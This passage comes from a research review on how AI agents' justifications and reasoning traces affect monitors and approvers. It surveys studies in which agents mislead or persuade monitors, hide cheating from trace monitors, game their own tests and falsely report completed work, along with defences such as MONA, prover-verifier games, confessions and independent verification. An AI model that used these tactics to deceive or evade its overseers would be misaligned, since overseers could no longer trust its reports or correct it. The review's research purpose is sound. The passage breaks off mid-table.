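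For one model, Qwen3-14B, Yang and colleagues estimated that these false alarms occurred in 54.7 per cent of cases. They multiplied the share of all outputs that the monitor flagged by the share of answers that the model kept. The result is accurate only if the monitor flagged models that resisted the hint as often as models that didn't. A monitor with any ability to tell them apart would raise fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues also never tested the monitor on the answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the trace helped overall.

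### Why the agent's text helps in some experiments and misleads in others

These results seem to conflict, since the agent's words help judges in some experiments and mislead them in others. One explanation is that the agent writes for different purposes. When it writes to work out a task, it benefits from noting its doubts and keeping an accurate account of what it has done. If nobody selects that text for its effect on a reader, it may also include things the agent would leave out of an argument. When the agent writes to win approval, it tends to omit or misstate whatever counts against the step.

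*Evaluating AI Agent Persuasion of Safety Monitors*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop study, tested agents that had to argue for actions that broke a monitor's rules. The most persuasive agent won approval for such actions 7 per cent of the time when the monitor saw only the action, 43 per cent when it also read a justification, and 54 per cent when it could read the reasoning trace as well. An agent is therefore not automatically more candid in its trace than in its justification. When its whole task is to obtain approval, it may rehearse its case in the trace, so that a monitor reading both sees the same argument twice.

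*Gaming the Judge* found that the agent's original reasoning helped judges recognise successful runs, while rewritten reasoning made them pass failed ones. Removing the original reasoning hardly changed precision, so there is little sign that it had helped judges catch failures. It mainly prevented false refusals. The evidence that reasoning traces expose misconduct comes from the other studies, which looked for hidden side tasks and deliberate cheating.

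Other findings don't fit a division by purpose. Advani's agents were talking to customers and had no judge to persuade, but they still made hundreds of false claims. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. For example, an agent whose biased reasoning has convinced it that a table is unused will sincerely say so in its trace.

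Whether an agent's reasoning helps or harms an approver's judgment can also depend on how capable the approver is. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that when models judge whether answers are correct, weaker judges tend to accept wrong answers because the reasoning reads fluently. Stronger judges use the reasoning more selectively, though high-quality but misleading reasoning can still fool them.

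None of these experiments isolates the effect of the agent's motive for writing. The rewriting experiments change what the text claims, and they show that false claims can sway a judge whatever the writer's motive. To isolate motive, researchers could have the same agent describe the same action twice, once when the approver's decision depends on the description and once when it doesn't, and compare the false approvals and false refusals. This test wouldn't measure the effects of training that rewards approval. Such training can change the agent's reasoning itself, including text that it didn't originally write for the approver.

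## Experiments that train an agent while its words are read

In the experiments so far, researchers varied the text that a judge read but left the agent unchanged. To measure the effect of showing justifications during training, they would have to train several copies of one agent on the same tasks with the same approver, varying only whether the approver reads the justification before rating each step. No published experiment appears to do this. The closest ones either vary the reward or train an agent one way and then have judges read its work with and without the reasoning.

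### Reasoning that earned no reward

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, towards one kind of behaviour in each of five settings and then told it to do the opposite. In one setting, the model received harmful requests, and another copy of Llama scored its responses from 1 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. In the other four, the model advised on a choice between a safe option and a gamble, or between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later. It scored 1 for recommending the option that the setting favoured and 0 otherwise.

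The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, but the reward depended on the answer. The only direct training pressure on the reasoning was a penalty when the model failed to separate it from the answer, so the model was not directly rewarded for reasoning that would persuade a reader.

Howe and Carroll tested the models by adding a "constitution" to the prompt, a set of principles that contradicted the training. For example, a model that had learned to favour immediate benefits was told to favour long-term ones. With more training, the models followed the constitution less often and more often started from a conclusion and looked for reasons to support it. In one case, the model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, which would help to combat racism.

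The researchers then used the original Llama 3 8B, without the extra training, as a monitor. It judged whether each response followed the spirit of the constitution, once from the answer alone and once from the answer and the reasoning together. They counted the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but passed when it also read the reasoning. This number rose during training in all five settings.

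The rise may not mean that the reasoning became more convincing, because the number of violations rose too. Suppose that, throughout training, reading the reasoning misleads the monitor about one violation in five. If the model breaks the constitution in 10 of 60 test cases early in training and in 50 of 60 later, the count goes from 2 to 10 even though the reasoning is no more persuasive. The count also leaves out any violations that the monitor caught only because it read the reasoning. It therefore shows that reading the reasoning can lead a weak monitor to abandon a correct verdict, but not whether the monitor would do better overall without it.

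The agent's reasoning misled a more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however much training the agent had received. In one of these cases, the agent was supposed to follow the constitution by choosing the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It chose the immediate one instead, remarking that it might not need the other in a year, and Gemini accepted this.

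Howe and Carroll don't regard a larger monitor as a full solution, because developers commonly use small, cheap models for monitoring. Having a small monitor pass doubtful cases to a larger one wouldn't be enough either, since a small monitor convinced by the agent's reasoning wouldn't flag the case as doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also much more capable than the agent, and someone monitoring one of the strongest available agents may not have a stronger model to use.

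The experiment has other limits. Howe and Carroll ran each version once, with 58 to 62 test cases, so they give no error bars. In the four settings about choices, the prompt told the model to say which answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. When they instead told the model just to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often on average. Strained reasoning usually still increased with training, though less smoothly.

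Most importantly for step-level approval, the misleading reasoning appeared even though the monitor's verdict was never the reward, so training had not selected the reasoning for its effect on a reader. If approval had been the reward, training would also have favoured the excuses that worked best on the monitor. This experiment can't show how much worse that would have made the problem.

### A summary that steers the next decision

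In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent's words did affect its reward, because it had to base each decision on its own summary. It earned 1 for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could be right at most 70 per cent of the time, for an average reward of

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more than this by slanting the tone of their summaries. To check that nationality was the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the same decision as the correct one. The reward of these agents fell sharply, while the reward of agents trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4. The pattern was the same across the five agents trained with each method.

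The agent had no private scratchpad for planning how to get around the nationality monitor. Even so, the average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide its use of nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed it only in a disguised form. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. Training can only strengthen what a model tries, and this model probably tried slanting its tone far more often than writing "English". An agent's text can therefore hide its real grounds even when nobody penalises it for stating them.

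The slant did not require any false statements. One application was fairly good because the applicant, a veterinary technician, earned $52,310 a year and spent $47,721. The agent's summary stressed that the applicant's credit history was missing and that the purpose of the loan was unknown. Both points were true, so a checker who compared the summary with the application would have found no errors. But they applied equally to every application in the experiment, because the researchers' template never included this information.

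Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether these summaries could sway a model other than the agent. They gave the summaries to a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that had not gone through the training and let it make the decisions. Early in the agent's training, this copy earned nearly as much from the summaries as the agent did, so the tone also worked on a model outside the training. The gap later widened, which suggests that the agent had developed signals it could read better than others could. An approver who stays outside the training is exposed mainly to the influence of tone.

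Even one-step training taught the agent to steer the unchanged model when the approval came from that model's decisions, but not when it came from the monitor's ratings. These two variants come closest to comparing one agent under two ways of approving its text. However, they differed in the source of the approval, and neither had an approver rate an action while seeing the agent's argument.

An agent can also mislead a reader who checks each of its statements. In the same paper's programming experiment, the agent wrote ten tests and code to pass them. A model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent had begun to write the same easy test ten times. For one sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the agent's code returned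 its input unchanged.

Each of the ten tests was correct, so the model that rated them had no grounds for marking any down. Like Milgrom's salesman, the agent had chosen favorable evidence. Its code passed its own tests but did badly on a better set that the researchers had held back. The agents trained with MONA received less reward from their own tests but did better on the held-back ones. Their training gave them no incentive to write easy tests, which increase reward only in the following step.

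### When the reader's verdict is the reward

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained language models on a reward that depended only on whether they persuaded. The models found effective shortcuts that the researchers classed as misaligned, and training could also make a model worse at recognising fabricated claims.

The researchers told the models in the prompt which strategies to use and which to avoid. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B and by 13.8 per cent for the larger Qwen3-8B. But the effect faded as training continued, and the models soon went back to the forbidden strategies. An instruction to justify steps honestly would probably wear off in a similar way if the agent were then rewarded for winning approval.

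With these instructions in the prompt, the models' reasoning traces indicated that they knew which strategies were forbidden, but their messages kept using them. Reading the trace would have helped an approver here, whereas in Howe and Carroll's experiment it misled the small monitor. This may be because Howe and Carroll's model used its trace to argue that its answer complied with the constitution, while the persuasion models had to persuade someone with the message and could leave the contradiction in the trace unresolved.

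Making the reward depend on an agent's reasoning trace can make the trace less useful for detecting misbehavior. Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that reading reasoning traces made reward hacking easier to detect. When they trained the agent hard against the monitor that read the traces, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Howe and Carroll cite this result as a reason not to reward a model directly for reasoning that looks trustworthy, since training may then hide the problem without removing it.

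Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. They give the example of an agent that makes money by emailing ransomware. A scanner would catch the malicious code at first, but if training penalised the agent each time, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. They argue that an agent trained with MONA would not learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the approver.

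That argument assumes that the scanner's verdict is not part of the approval. If an approver reads the trace and gives a lower rating when it mentions cheating, the agent can raise its rating within the same step by leaving the cheating out of the trace, and MONA doesn't prevent that. Letting traces count towards the reward tends to make them less reliable for monitoring.

Rewarding correctness instead of the reader's opinion is one way to weaken the incentive to persuade. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of reward when training models to answer questions and write programs. One reward was an imperfect substitute for correctness, as rewards based on human approval usually are. Models earned the other only if the answer was correct or the program passed every test.

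With the accurate reward, the models gave more correct answers, but human evaluators approved only slightly more of their work than before, or less. False approvals rose much less than with the imperfect reward. Because the models gained nothing by sounding right, they did not learn to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses as much.

Agents rewarded for correctness had not learned to explain themselves either. On the question-answering task, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and people tended to mark the answers as "unsure". On the programming task, people judged the code. They became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. Rewarding correctness therefore removes much of the pressure to mislead, but an approver who depends on the explanation may find it of little use.

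### Rewarding arguments that a weaker checker can follow

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its explanations harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct could do so reliably with solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most needed to notice mistakes.

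Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which is given only the problem and the solution, estimates whether the solution is correct. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it earns reward for wrong ones that do. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on correct and wrong solutions from all the rounds so far.

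They were aiming for two properties, which they define for a prover and verifier together:

- Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

In step-level approval, a completeness failure is a false refusal of a correct solution, and a soundness failure is a false approval. The sneaky role produces arguments that would cause false approvals so that the verifier can learn to reject them before it has to rely on anyone's claims.

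The reward that worked best is easiest to see for the helpful role. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution that the verifier scores 0.6 above average gets a reward of 0.6, and a wrong solution with the same score gets −0.6. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, which is lower than the wrong solution's reward. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately to prioritize convincing the verifier over being correct, although their theory puts correctness first.

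They also tried a reward that follows the theory more closely, in which the helpful prover earns the verifier's score when it is correct and a fixed penalty when it is wrong. The verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about mathematics. An approver trained on examples of honest and dishonest justifications could likewise learn to tell them apart by style.

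A third version gave the prover no role and rewarded it only by the verifier's score, which is closest to rewarding an agent for approval alone.

| What the prover earned its reward for | Accuracy of its solutions | How well people could judge them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Highest | Worse as training went on |
| Correct answers that convinced the verifier | Higher than before training, but not as high as with the reward for correct answers alone | Better from round to round, and in the end about as well as before training |
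| Convincing the verifier | Fell below 20 per cent in a typical round | No clear change from round to round |

The researchers kept training the prover in each round until its accuracy dropped to 20 per cent, so the useful measure is how long this took. It generally took longer in later rounds, because the verifier had learned from earlier attempts to fool it. Some verifiers became so robust that the prover couldn't bring its accuracy down within 8,000 training steps. Retraining the approver can therefore offset some of what the agent learns about persuasion, but there was no good evidence that it made the solutions easier for people to judge.

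The second row is the encouraging one, because only a small model checked the solutions during training, yet people also found them easier to judge. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler from round to round, and people spotted fewer of them. The researchers warn that the part with people was a pilot study with flaws in its design (as was the test with people in the third row). The same training that produces clear arguments also produces a model practised at hiding errors, and a developer would have to make sure nobody uses that model by mistake.

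The size of the verifier mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the solutions were both weak and hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. (The researchers did not tune the settings separately for every size, so some of these failures may be avoidable.)

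Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy, compared with training for correct answers alone, a legibility tax. They suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem in its own way and a second model turn the solution into a readable argument. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea. The solver stays fixed, and a translator rewrites its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

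This division would also help with an agent that proposes actions. If a separate model wrote the database agent's messages and the agent's own training didn't depend on them, better wording would no longer make the deletion itself more likely. But the translator has to defend whatever the solver has chosen, even if it's wrong. A faithful translation should make the solver's mistake easier to see, so a translator rewarded for acceptance would do better by hiding it.

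Such games are hard to use for step-level approval mainly because they need the right answers. Kirchner and colleagues used problems with known solutions, and both the prover's reward and the verifier's training depended on those solutions. Nobody has a known right answer for whether to delete `orders_2019`. Waiting to see what happens would supply one, but would also bring back the outcome-based reward that MONA is meant to exclude. Designers could train the prover and verifier on past or invented cases whose answers they know, and hope that the prover still writes checkable arguments in new cases. Kirchner and colleagues used a single, fairly easy set of problems and did not test this.

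### A separate report rewarded for honesty

A prover still gains when its reader accepts the solution. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this incentive. After the model answers, it is asked to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

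Saunders also proposed a separate reward for the explanation, but only for new information, whereas a model can earn a full reward by confessing to the same trick repeatedly.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. These labels were a justification inside the answer that a hurried grader might believe. In its confession, the model reported that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words and that the answer had not met the requirement.

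OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. It put the average probability that the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess at 4.4 per cent. On that wording, the share of violations that stayed hidden depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations, and if it did so a fifth of the time, 22 per cent. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to genuine confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

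OpenAI also ran a test in which a weaker, easily fooled model scored both the answers and the confessions. The agent learned to exploit this judge, and its answers received higher scores from the judge while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. The confessions improved over the same period, until the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. Unlike the prover-verifier game, confession training doesn't require anyone to know whether the model followed its instructions.

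Keeping the admission from affecting the main reward matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5, and that a shortcut earns 0.9 if the approver doesn't know about it and 0.1 if the approver does. A confession earns 1 if its judge considers it honest and 0 otherwise, and the judge detects a false denial with probability $p$. The approver can learn about the shortcut only from the confession.

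| What the agent does | Reward if the approver never reads the confession | Reward if the approver reads it before rating |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and says so | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and admits it | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Takes the shortcut and denies it | $1.9 - p$ | $1.9 - p$ |

If the approver never reads the confession, the agent does best by taking the shortcut and admitting it, however rarely the judge catches a lie. The designers get an honest report, but the shortcuts continue. If the approver does read it, the agent does best by working honestly when the judge catches more than 40 per cent of false denials, and the shortcuts stop. When the judge catches fewer, the agent does best by taking the shortcut and lying about it, which leaves the designers worse off than if they had kept the two rewards separate.

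OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. In everyday use, where no training follows, an approver could read the confession and refuse the action without giving the agent a reason to lie next time. This would fail if developers later trained the agent on those refusals.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a test of the opposite policy, in which a model received less reward on programming tasks if it reported that it had cheated. When the penalty was high enough, 17 to 18 per cent of attempts were honest solutions that also passed a hidden check, compared with 3 to 6 per cent in ordinary training. By the end of runs of 360 training steps, the model cheated in 0.8 per cent of attempts. On these tasks, then, penalising the reports did not lead the model to cheat and deny it on a large scale.

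The self-report penalty also penalized honest work. Honest solutions that passed their tests received an average self-report score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 from a cheating detector that the same paper proposes. Over the last hundred steps of the longer runs, 16.8 per cent of attempts were honest and successful with the self-report penalty and 21.5 per cent with the detector, a difference that could be due to chance.

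OpenAI calls its results a proof of concept because it trained with relatively little computing power and data. The model's confessions also cover only whether it followed its instructions and where it was unsure, which is less than an approver has to decide. If the database agent sincerely believes that nobody needs `orders_2019`, it can confess honestly and still delete the table, which the accounts department opens every January.

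## Experiments on checking the justification or judging before reading it

An agent can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed. To catch such a mistake, the approver needs information from another source, and can get it without hiding the agent's message. Someone can check the message's factual claims against evidence the agent didn't write, or the approver or a third party can assess the step before reading the message.

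### Checking one claim at a time

Separate verification starts by splitting the justification into single claims. In the system described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a pointer to its evidence, such as an entry in the run's record or a value in a file. The system rejects claims with missing pointers before it evaluates their content. It then mechanically checks what it can, such as whether a recorded action shows up in the final state, and passes claims that need interpretation to another checker.

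Suppose the database agent writes: "Nothing has read orders_2019 for ninety days, last night's backup includes it and no scheduled job uses it, so it can go." An invented check might produce these findings:

| Claim | Evidence the agent did not write | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has read the table for ninety days | The database's own access log | True, but the log has no older entries |
| Last night's backup includes the table | The backup system's list of files | False |
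| No scheduled job uses the table | The job list on the main server | Undecidable, because the accounts department runs its own jobs |
| It can go | None | A judgement for the approver |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) also lets a checker call a claim undecidable. Its worked example is about whether an agent had permission for every external email it sent. For one email, three separately written logs agree, and the mail server's log includes the user's approval. For another, the agent's log contains no permission, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour.

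In the same example, the mail gateway shows four emails with attachments sent from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The log has a valid signature, but that doesn't prove it is complete. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Designers have to decide how much weight to give a claim that checking can neither confirm nor refute. If such a claim raises the rating as much as a confirmed one, training will favour claims that nobody can check.

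### True claims that mislead

The ninety-day claim passes the check because it is true, even though the accounts department opens the table every January. The check doesn't establish how much the approver can conclude from the claim.

Suppose that one in five tables that look unused is needed once a year, on a day that could fall anywhere in the year, and that the rest are abandoned. A ninety-day log misses a yearly use about 75 per cent of the time. After finding no reads in the log, the approver should put the chance that someone needs the table at

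$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8} \approx 0.16$$

This is barely lower than the 0.20 the approver started with. A log covering a full year would have settled the question.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found the same kind of gap in real work between what an agent did and the broader outcome it claimed. One agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin still hung the next time the user tried it. A checker who asked only whether the test had run and passed would have confirmed the agent's evidence.

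Designers can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence each kind of step needs, as the listener does in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. For deleting a table, they might require an access log covering at least a year and a reply from every department that uses the database. The ninety-day claim would then be true but insufficient. This protects only against problems the designers think of, such as a table being used only once a year.

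### Where simple checks help most

Agents often misreport what they have done, and even a simple check can help a lot when they do. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), accepting the agents' reports led to false completions in 21 of 56 runs. Checking the system's actual state when the agent reported reduced this to 1 of 56. In a set of runs with faults, accepting the reports led to false completions in 37 of 56.

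Some false claims are easy to expose because the log contains no action that could have made them true. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another agent claimed to have created a request to merge its code, but it had only looked at the results of an automated run and some configuration files.

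Catching other false claims requires a closer comparison, such as checking the delivered file against the versions the agent tested. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed that its final program produced the required reports in both development cases. It had run only earlier versions, all of which differed from the file it delivered.

In the building and improvement tasks, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. A checker with little time should therefore start with claims of completion. This order might stop working if training rewarded agents for admitting failure.

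The automated detector tested in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* missed some false claims and flagged some true ones, so the paper recommends using it to support review rather than replace it.

### Evidence from before the action

Most of these checks took place after the agent had finished, when the evidence included the results of its work. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on directly observing an action's results. Under MONA, the approver may open the access log, look for a backup, read the company's calendar of yearly reports or ask the accounts department. The approver may not wait until January, after the table has been deleted, and lower the rating if the tax return is late.

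The current state of the database includes the effects of the agent's earlier steps, and the approver may take those into account. If the agent switched off logging last week, the approver can notice the gap in the log and refuse the deletion.

MONA and separate verification complement each other because MONA removes the reward for tampering with the log in an earlier step, and the checker can catch a lie about the log within a single step.

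### Judges that inspect the evidence themselves

A judge model with tools can look for evidence without being given a list of claims. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that builds its verdict from explicit checks, at least one of which must obtain evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgement in light of another check's findings.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help models judge agents' work. The models judged 516 records of agents searching the web, working with files and databases, or using office software, and two of the models did so both with and without tools. For the file, database and office tasks, the tools let the models inspect the state the agent had left behind. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

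| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

The gain of about 13 points is large, but the scores are less impressive than they look because F1 doesn't count correct rejections of failed work. If half the runs succeed, a judge that approves every run scores 67. The database tasks had roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, and GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67.3 on them, no better on this measure than approving everything. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 72.7 on the same tasks.

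Choosing a stronger model can also help as much as adding tools. Gemini 3 Pro without tools outscored GPT-5 mini with them, although Shi and colleagues describe their tool-using judges as consistently better than the strongest models without tools. More rounds of tool use improved the judges, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning and 73.8 with high reasoning.

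*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automated verifiers agreed with people less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded. The paper attributes this to the greater subjectivity of judging the process. Someone approving a single step has to judge whether it is sensible and can't yet check the final outcome, such as whether a database contains the right rows. Error rates measured on finished work may therefore make step-level approval look easier than it is.

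### Reading activations instead of the trace

Evidence can also come from the agent's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small statistical model that uses a language model's activations to predict something about that model. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared probes with a monitor that read the reasoning trace.

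The researchers gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring one option. The hint might be an expert's supposed opinion, an answer already filled in for the model, or a tag in the question's data. They counted a model's reasoning as motivated by the hint if the model switched to the hinted option, and its answer as merely agreeing with the hint if it would have chosen that option anyway. The probes had to distinguish these cases using only the activations, while GPT-5 nano read the prompt, the trace and the answer.

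Probes applied at the end of the reasoning outperformed GPT-5 nano on all three models, though by a smaller margin on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the whole trace. An approver could use such an early probe to spot when the agent may be about to argue for a decision it has already made.

The comparison favoured the probes. They were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same model, with the same kind of question and hint, while GPT-5 nano had only instructions. For two of the three kinds of hint, the researchers also excluded traces containing words such as "hint" or "expert", which would have been the easiest cases for a reader. A larger monitor, or one given labelled examples, might have narrowed the gap.

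A probe of this kind also can't check whether a claim is true. It might show that the database agent settled on deleting the table before considering any reasons, but it can't show that the accounts department needs the table. An agent can rationalise a good decision, or reason carefully and still reach a bad one because the log it relied on was too short. If the probe's score counted towards the reward, training might also teach the agent to avoid the patterns the probe detects, as it taught models to stop mentioning cheating in their traces.

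### People who decide before seeing the advice

An approver who reads the agent's justification first may never form a separate view. Decision researchers call this anchoring, because people start from the recommendation and don't move far enough from it. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation is one cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes them think before accepting advice.

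*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared cognitive forcing with showing people explanations for an AI's recommendations. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more. It most helped people high in "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, so someone who finds approving an agent's steps tedious may gain less.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that participants in the earlier research gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose its approval screen based on approvers' preferences could end up with the least effective version.

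Less over-reliance means fewer false approvals, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions overall. People who commit to an answer may also reject good advice that contradicts it, which would cause false refusals. An experiment on step-level approval would have to count both false approvals and false refusals.

Forecasts also take time. If a short one takes two minutes to write, an approver who handles 200 steps a day would spend more than six and a half hours on forecasts alone. A company could ask for them only before deletions, payments and other steps that are hard to undo.

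### Model judges that don't see the agent's account

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested something close to an independent account by comparing three judges that used the same model and the same list of possible harms. One judge read the record of what an agent had done and said. Another never saw the record but had tools to inspect the computer or website afterwards. The third had both the record and the tools.

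In two of the three environments, the judge without the record caught many more harms than the judge that read it. When agents worked through a command line, the judge without the record caught 89 per cent of harms and the other caught 68 per cent. When agents used a browser, the figures were 95 and 23 per cent. A browser record may show only that the agent clicked a button, not what the click changed.

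The third environment, OS-Harm, is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of error because it includes many harmless runs. The counts below cover the 147 runs on which both separate judges gave a verdict. The last two rows combine those verdicts under different rules.

| A run fails if | False approvals among 61 harmful runs | False refusals among 86 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge with the record objects | 20 | 6 |
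| The judge with tools objects | 22 | 14 |
| The judge with both objects | 19 | 14 |
| Either separate judge objects | 14 | 15 |
| Both separate judges object | 28 | 5 |

Using both the judge with tools and the judge with the record, and failing a run if either objects, gives 6 fewer false approvals and 9 more false refusals than using the judge with the record alone. If only 5 runs in 100 were harmful, adding the second judge would be worthwhile if a false approval were at least about 20 times as bad as a false refusal. But people labelled these runs from the record, so some of the apparent false refusals may be correct refusals of runs with harms that the labellers couldn't see.

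The judge without the record was also unaffected by reassuring language, because it never saw any. In a small test, the agent carried out the same harmful command while the researchers varied what the task asked it to report. When they added a preamble saying the action was authorised, the judge reading the record caught 1 of 6 harmful runs, down from 4 of 6. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. The judge with tools but no record caught all 6 each time.

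Some harms were visible only in the record. In one run the agent had deleted files, and the judge with tools couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. An approver who looks before the deletion doesn't have this problem, because the file is still there. In eight other runs the harm was that the agent followed a malicious instruction, and this left nothing unusual behind.

On the OS-Harm runs, the judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls per run with tools alone and 12.6 when it also had the record. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops investigating on its own when it has an account of what happened. With the record, each run took 94 seconds instead of 148 and cost about 2 cents instead of 4.

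It is less clear that the judge with both sources lost accuracy by checking less. According to the paper's summary, it missed more harms than the judge with tools alone. But it caught 91 per cent of harms in the command-line environment and 69 per cent on OS-Harm, both slightly more than the judge with tools alone, and caught fewer only in the browser. The record may have helped it decide where to look. The better-supported advantage of keeping the judges separate is that each catches harms the other misses.

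### Whether the justification still sways a judge that has checked

An independent account helps little if the approver abandons it after reading the agent's message. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how easily judges with tools give up a conclusion that their own evidence supports. They told each judge, in a note, that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and confidently reached a verdict. This verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge usually gave without the note.

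The note led judges to reverse up to 40 per cent of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the run anyway. In 67 to 75 per cent of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge likewise investigated much as before and stated the right conclusion, then overrode it to agree with the expert.

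Checking more did not protect the Claude judges either. They gave in more often in runs where they investigated longer, although harder cases may have caused both. The two open-weight judges gave in less often when they investigated more.

An agent's justification would probably affect verdicts less than this note did. When Brown and colleagues placed the same sentence among the agent's own turns in the record, it moved verdicts about half as much. An agent seeking approval also claims success, and on four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of success overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure. The exception was a set of programming tasks, and agents already do much of their work in programming.

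The note could also help. When the judge's usual verdict was wrong, the note contradicting it was right. Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
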